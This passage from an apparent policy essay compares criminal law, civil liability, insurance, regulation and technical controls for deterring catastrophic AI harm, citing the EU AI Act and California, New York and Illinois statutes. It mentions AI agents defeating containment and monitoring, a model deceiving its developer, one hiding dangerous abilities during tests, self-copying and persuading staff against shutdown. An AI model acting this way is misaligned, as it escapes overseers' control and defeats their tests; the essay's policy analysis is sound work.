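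Insurance can add to the money available. Weil believes that policies now stop at around $10 billion. A policy of that size would raise the share of the damages that someone could pay from 5 per cent to 5.1 per cent. A $1 trillion policy, the threshold he used in his paper, would raise it to 15 per cent. Covering everything would require a $9.5 trillion policy, which is far more than the capital of all the world's reinsurers (the companies that insure insurance companies), so an insurer that sold one would also be judgment-proof.

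If full cover existed, the premium would be at least $9.5 billion, and an insurer that trusted the $2 billion safety measure could cut it by almost half. The developer would then have a financial reason to adopt the measure before any harm occurred. Van der Merwe and colleagues think premiums might influence companies more reliably than the distant prospect of a lawsuit, although they note doubts about how well insurers can monitor their customers. Insurers may also be unable to price a risk that has no history.

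Governments have dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it. Victims should be paid quickly up to that limit, but the damage from an accident can exceed it. The state can also promise to cover losses above what private insurers will pay. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions whether taxpayers should support private technological risks in this way when the public benefit is unclear. If the government charged nothing for its promise, the developer would have no more reason to be careful than before.

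### How far prison closes the gap

An executive can serve a prison sentence even if he and his company are bankrupt. But the threat of prison for causing a catastrophe would add very little deterrence, because he would almost certainly never be convicted.

The threat of prison is a much stronger deterrent if failing to adopt the $2 billion safety measure is itself a crime. Going without the measure is worth $1.75 billion to the company, so an executive who owns 1 per cent of the shares gains $17.5 million. Suppose the sentence is two years, the chance of punishment is 30 per cent, and the executive would pay $50 million to avoid a year in prison. The threat is then equivalent to a $30 million loss, which is more than he would gain, so he adopts the measure. A founder who owns 10 per cent gains $175 million and might take the risk, although someone that rich would probably also pay more than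 $50 million to avoid a year in prison.

The criminal offence works in this example only because officials already know which safety measure to require. The threat of prison for breaking a specific rule encourages a company only to obey that rule, and a prison sentence doesn't compensate the victims. Damages, when the company can pay them, encourage it to look for precautions that nobody has thought of yet.

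### What AI statutes require now

Existing statutes rely on regulation and use civil or administrative penalties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines for prohibited practices, such as social scoring, can reach 7 per cent.

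California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Two other states have since passed similar laws. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 (on the 27th, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. All three laws place their main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

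| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Independent audits | Maximum penalty | Kind of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fines for these models since August 2026 | Without undue delay | No, but the Commission can evaluate models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Administrative |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation | Civil |
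| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Civil |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Civil |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million every 26 minutes, and its maximum European penalty would be $600 million. Legislators originally proposed higher American penalties. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they reduced SB 53's maximum from $10 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that New York's limits fell from $10 million and $30 million.

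None of the American laws sets a general standard of safety. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. The developer may weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Illinois copied much of this but became the first state to require independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must not make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

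The reporting duties in California and Illinois also leave out some alarming events. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts if it is used to get around the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. It is debatable whether the July intrusion met that description, so a developer might not have had to report it.

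In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can seek the penalties shown in the table. In California, employees can also sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger.

### Where regulation works and where it fails

Regulation lets officials act before anyone is hurt. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that this matters most for fast or irreversible harms, because a later remedy may be useless. Regulation also binds developers who wrongly believe their systems are safe and so don't expect to pay damages.

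The drawback of regulation is that officials have to predict the harm, which is hard for a technology with so many uses, and they may restrict harmless work by mistake. They also know less about AI than the companies do, and those companies will lobby them. Courts in 50 states are harder to influence than one agency, which is a good reason to keep civil liability alongside regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues want both, but would probably choose regulation if they had to choose one.

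A company can also follow regulations formally without addressing the real dangers. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that formal procedures hid a habit of overlooking uncomfortable knowledge. The same could happen at an AI developer that focused on paperwork. If following the rules does not protect a company from lawsuits, civil liability still gives it a reason to fix dangers that the paperwork doesn't cover. Weil wants legislators to state explicitly that new AI rules don't replace people's right to sue.

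### Criminal penalties behind a regulator

Criminal law could make it harder for companies to deceive or ignore a regulator. Van der Merwe and his co-authors give it a similar role, as a penalty for egregious breaches of safety rules.

A legislature could start by criminalising deception in official tests. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to US charges and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal fine, and a court sentenced one of its managers, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years in prison. Prosecutors did not have to identify anyone the pollution had killed. A developer that trained a model to hide a dangerous ability during official tests would be doing much the same thing.

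SB 53 already imposes civil penalties for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Lying to a federal agency can bring five years in prison, but developers send their SB 53 reports to a state office. California could keep the civil penalty for careless statements and make deliberate lies a crime. As in the L'Aquila case, speakers could then go to prison for reassurance they knew to be unfounded, but not for an honest mistake about risk.

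Refusing an order to stop is another good candidate for a criminal offence. A British workplace safety inspector who believes that an activity risks serious injury can issue a notice that bans it immediately. Anyone who ignores the notice can be imprisoned for up to two years, and an appeal does not normally suspend it. Under a similar law for AI, an inspector who saw AI agents reaching the internet during a test could order the company to end it. If the chief executive carried on, the prosecutor would have to prove only that he knew about the order and disobeyed it, and would not need expert evidence about the risk of human extinction.

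American states have not created any power to order a developer to stop dangerous work, so there is no such order to disobey. The statutes in California and Illinois do not let officials halt a training run because it is dangerous. From January, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which a state agency can impose itself after a hearing. By contrast, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine it for refusing.

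Obstructing inspectors needs a serious penalty because otherwise a company can save money by doing it. If a company's records would expose it to a $600 million fine, and the fine for keeping the inspector out is $1 million, it will keep the inspector out. The threat of prison for managers who refuse entry or delete records makes obstruction much less attractive.

All of these crimes depend on a regulator who asks the right questions. A company that truthfully reports that it does not know whether its model is dangerous has not lied. The threat of prison may also make companies describe their safety work in vague terms that nobody could call false. A law can limit this by specifying what they must report, as Illinois does with the contents of its audits.

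### Measures that act on the system

Prison, damages and fines affect people, who may then change what an AI system does. Technical measures act on the system itself, so they are the only tools discussed here that could directly stop an agent already breaking into a hospital's computers. Developers use four main kinds:

- Safety testing looks for dangerous abilities and behaviour before a system can do damage.
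- Containment keeps a system where it can't reach the internet or other people's computers.
- Monitoring means that people or other programs watch what the system does.
- Shutdown cuts off its computing power and its passwords.

Technical safety measures work best together. If containment, monitoring and shutdown each fail 10 per cent of the time and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in 1,000 times. But if the same software flaw causes every failure, all three fail together 10 per cent of the time. A capable agent may look for such a flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents defeated containment and, in places, monitoring.

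A law can require these measures. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier California proposals would have required a "kill switch" for certain AI systems, but SB 53 does not. Such a switch would be useful while a model ran only on its developer's computers, but much less useful if the model had copied itself elsewhere or if a superintelligent system had persuaded the staff not to use it.

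A legislature can't fill gaps in scientific knowledge by threatening penalties. Weil says even the leading laboratories don't know how to build safe systems. A law that requires proof of safety therefore amounts to a ban until somebody can provide that proof, and legislators may want such a ban. They can also fund research and require companies to share what they learn from accidents so that others don't repeat them.

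Some technical measures protect potential victims without involving the AI system that poses the risk. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend such measures where possible, including better ventilation against airborne pathogens, faster vaccines, and AI programs that find and repair software flaws. These protect people even when the attacker is abroad or unknown. They are more promising against terrorists and ordinary hackers than against a superintelligence, which could presumably look for whatever its victims had failed to protect.

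### The tools side by side

| Tool | Timing | Proof needed | Who starts the case | Effect on an insolvent firm | Effect after a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Before harm, if the offence is breaking a rule or creating a danger; otherwise after | Beyond reasonable doubt, usually including a guilty mind | Prosecutors | Executives can still go to prison, but the firm can't pay its fines | Trials only if courts survive |
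| Civil liability | After harm, though fear of a lawsuit can work earlier | More likely than not that the firm caused the harm, and was negligent unless liability is strict | Mostly the victims | Victims share the remaining assets and any insurance | Partial compensation if courts survive |
| Regulation | Mostly before harm | Evidence of a broken rule; less to refuse permission or order a stop, where the law allows it | Officials | Fines go unpaid, but officials can still stop the work if they have that power | Can restrict the remaining developers if the state survives |
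| Technical measures | During development and use | None in court, but engineers need evidence that they work | Nobody has to | They may lapse if nobody pays the staff | May limit the damage if people can still control the system |

Technical measures can fail when a developer becomes insolvent, because it may dismiss the staff who monitor its AI agents before it shuts the agents down. A regulator could require developers to set money aside for closing down safely, as nuclear operators do for dismantling their reactors.

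### The case for adding criminal penalties

The case for criminal penalties is strongest when a developer is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. The developer in this example expects to pay damages of only 5 per cent of the expected harm, no insurer can cover the rest, and a $1 million fine is trivial. The $2 billion safety measure would work, but someone has to decide to pay for it, and a prison sentence would affect that person directly, whatever happened to the company.

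Supporters can defend criminal penalties as one measure among several. The two reviews of corporate deterrence found no reliable effect from punishment alone, but a small benefit from combining several measures. Criminal penalties would also strengthen the other measures, because regulators, insurers and courts could rely more on what developers tell them if executives risked prison for lying.

Criminal law can also respond to defiance that financial penalties can't deter. A developer who believes he is saving the world may accept even the risk of prison, but the police can stop him by arresting him while the company is still appealing against a fine.

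### The case against

Opponents can reply that a legislature hasn't yet tried the milder tools properly. It could raise the maximum fine from $1 million to the European level, require permission for large training runs, and let officials cut off electricity to a data centre that lacked permission. It could also take back executives' bonuses and ban the executives from the industry. These civil measures need less proof than a criminal trial and can happen sooner.

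Civil law already carries some threat of prison, because judges can jail people who defy a court order. California's attorney general has asked a court to order changes at OpenAI. If he wins and the company's executives refuse to comply, they could be jailed for contempt without any new criminal law. An inspector's stop order is faster if disobeying it is itself a crime, because the inspector doesn't have to win a case first. But a regulator that could reach a judge within hours would be nearly as fast.

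Criminal investigations also make people less willing to cooperate with inspectors. An engineer who might go to prison will want a lawyer before she tells an inspector what went wrong, and she can refuse to give answers that would incriminate her. Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages companies from looking for risks is also stronger when the liability is criminal.

That objection is strong against crimes that punish bad judgment or bad luck, but weak against a crime of lying to inspectors, because people who lie to inspectors are already not cooperating. The harder problem for that crime is the shortage of inspectors. In the three American states with frontier AI laws, the closest thing to inspectors will be the auditors who begin work in Illinois in 2028. The Illinois law has only civil penalties for a company that misleads the public about what it is doing.
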